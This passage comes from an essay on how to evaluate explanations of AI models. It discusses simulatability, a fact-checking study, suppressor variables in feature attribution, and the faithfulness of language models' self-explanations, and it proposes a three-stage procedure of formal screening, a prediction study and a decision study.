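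The two tasks also need different information. Someone who can see a recommendation doesn't need to predict it, but does need to know whether it is right. If a model answers that penguins can fly because all birds can, its explanation makes the answer easy to predict but won't reveal the mistake to someone who knows nothing about penguins. Simulatability is more directly useful when people actually need to anticipate a model's behaviour, as when a hospital decides which kinds of scan a model can read unsupervised. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether higher simulatability improves any practical use of explanations, such as finding faults in a model.

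### Fact-checking with the evidence available

People may also have a better source of information than the explanation. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, for example that a wind turbine never generates as much energy as it takes to build. The system labelled each claim true or false and showed a level of certainty. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They could click to read the two documents the system had based its verdict on.

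The first group saw an explanation of why the system was certain or uncertain, which pointed out where the documents agreed or conflicted. The second group saw reasons for the verdict, and the third saw only the verdict and the level of certainty.

| | Reasons for certainty | Reasons for verdict | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was correct | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was incorrect | 32% | 39% | 36% |
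| Opened every document | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Reported using the documents | 65% | 71% | 68% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdict, whether it was correct or not, but people who were given no reasons were more likely to open every document. Overall, participants reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions and the explanations in 52%. Some said the explanations helped them spot errors in the AI's logic, especially when the explanation and the evidence didn't match.

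Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence compensated for the differences between explanations. That is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without them. It was also too small to detect differences between the groups that were less than moderate.

In trial sessions, participants had unlimited time to decide whether each claim was true, and they often focused on the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. To draw attention back to the AI, the researchers then changed the question to whether to use its verdict and added a five-minute limit. The explanations might therefore matter even less in ordinary fact-checking than they did in the experiment.

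A developer who required only that explanations be simulatable would have no reason to provide the documents. For fact-checking, it may be better to require that an explanation direct readers to the passage they need to check. That would also fit Hong and Roth's finding that one quoted sentence helped a simulator more than a model's own post-hoc explanation.

### Whether correctness or usefulness comes first

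Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) that researchers should define what makes an explanation correct before they ask whether people find it useful. Their main example is the suppressor variable, a feature that carries no information about the answer but helps a model interpret another feature. Suppose blood pressure normally rises with age, and a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. A good model will use age to adjust the blood pressure reading, even though older people are no more likely to have the disease.

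The simplest version has two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and a target *y* that the model has to estimate. If *x*₂ is unrelated to *y*, and *x*₁ = *y* − *x*₂, the best model is

estimate = *x*₁ + *x*₂

This recovers *y* exactly. Both features have a weight of 1, although *x*₂ is statistically independent of *y*. Haufe and colleagues propose that an explanation should mark a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations can all break this rule. Common tests of faithfulness don't detect the problem, because they check whether removing an "important" feature makes the model less accurate, and removing a suppressor such as *x*₂ does.

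Human judges may not catch it either. A doctor who sees that age is important to the model might wrongly conclude that the disease is linked to age, or might know that it isn't and reject a sound model. A simulatability test could miss the same error. Someone who knows that the model lowers its estimate for older patients with the same blood pressure can predict its outputs correctly and still wrongly believe that age protects against the disease.

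Haufe and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations did not improve people's performance with an AI. They attribute such results to biases that make people unreliable judges of explanations, but the results could equally mean that the explanations weren't useful. An explanation meant to help people with those biases fails if it doesn't help them, even if it is formally correct. In the Island Game, correct explanations made people worse at finding wins in three moves.

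Suh and colleagues want human evidence for any claim that a method makes a model explainable to people. They compare an explanation to a signal, which works only if someone receives and understands it. They report that fewer than 1% of papers provide such evidence. That figure is probably too low, but a comparison within the papers they read is more reliable. Of the 237 relevant papers whose titles or abstracts used a phrase such as "user evaluation", 109 reported no test with people.

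Many of the tests researchers ran were weak. Thirteen of the other 128 papers didn't state how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Some researchers asked only "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" or compared their explanation with an obviously bad one that contained grammatical errors. More studies of this kind would add little, because they measure approval instead of what people can do with an explanation.

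Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that researchers should also judge language models' self-explanations by whether they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They doubt that existing tests can establish whether a self-explanation is faithful, because a model may change its answer when someone repeats the question or removes a comma, or keep the same answer after researchers delete the words that were supposed to matter.

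However, they call usefulness a complement to faithfulness, "not a substitute", because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They also suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, rather than as accounts of how a model reached its answer. These two positions are hard to combine, since an argument can be useful even if it played no part in the model's decision.

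The conflict is easier to resolve if we separate questions about the world from questions about the model. If a language model lists the evidence for and against a diagnosis, a doctor can check it against the patient's records, so it may not matter whether the model used that evidence. But if an auditor asks whether a model used an applicant's race, a persuasive answer that misdescribes the model is worse than no answer. The auditor can't check the answer just by reading it, so in this case the formal test has to come first.

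A formal test is not enough on its own. Haufe and colleagues begin their procedure by finding out what people need to know, and they accept that no formal proof can show that a definition captures this. When an explanation is meant to help people, a study of people doing the real task can check whether it does.

### A procedure in three stages

Before choosing a definition, developers should find out who will use the explanations and what those people have to decide. Test inputs should come from the situations in which they make those decisions. A loan applicant may only need to know about small changes to her own finances, while an auditor needs to compare very different applicants.

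The first stage, formal screening, uses language models as simulators to remove clearly bad explanations. Poché and colleagues recommend including an unusually large share of cases the explained model got wrong, because otherwise a simulator can score well just by solving the task itself. They also recommend using several simulators and adding a control explanation that only leaks the answer. Using several simulators doesn't provide several independent judgments, though, since three of those they tested made the same prediction about 85% of the time. If the leaking explanation scores highest, or if a simulator predicts just as well with another model's explanations, the developer should correct the test before recruiting participants.

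The second stage is a small prediction study that repeats the test with people who resemble the intended users. One group sees explanations and a separate group doesn't, which avoids practice effects. Everyone has to answer every question. The study should include some explanations that scored well in the screening and some that scored badly, so that the developer can check whether explanations with better formal scores also help people predict better.

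The number of predictions a study needs depends on the smallest improvement that would matter. If people are right 70% of the time without explanations, the study needs about 290 predictions per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 80%, and about 1,250 for the same chance of detecting a rise to 75%. If each person makes 32 predictions, that is about nine people per group for the larger rise and about 40 for the smaller one. These are minimum figures, because one person's predictions tend to resemble one another.

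In the third stage, people make the actual decision with the time and information they would normally have. Some have no AI, some see only its output, and others also see different explanations. The developer should report accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and where it is wrong, since Buçinca and colleagues found a difference only when it was wrong. Participants shouldn't think aloud while the developer measures their performance, because thinking aloud may make them read more carefully than usual.

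The results of the last two stages can show what is wrong with the definition:

| Result | Possible cause | What to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Language models predict better with the explanation, but people don't | People lack knowledge that the simulator has, or can't remember the details | Count a prediction only if the intended users could make it; limit length and technical terms |
| People predict better, but their decisions don't improve | They don't read the explanation, or they need to judge the output, not predict it | Measure whether people detect mistakes, or require a reference to evidence they can check |
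| Decisions improve when the AI is right but get worse when it is wrong | The explanation persuades people whatever the quality of the output | Score the two kinds of case separately and set a minimum for each |
| An explanation that failed the screening helps people most | The definition penalises something useful, or the explanation helps without being faithful | Test its faithfulness before relaxing the definition |

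A single explanation that fails in the third stage doesn't refute the definition, because the explanation may just be badly written. The evidence against the definition is much stronger if explanations with high formal scores repeatedly lead to no better decisions than those with low scores.
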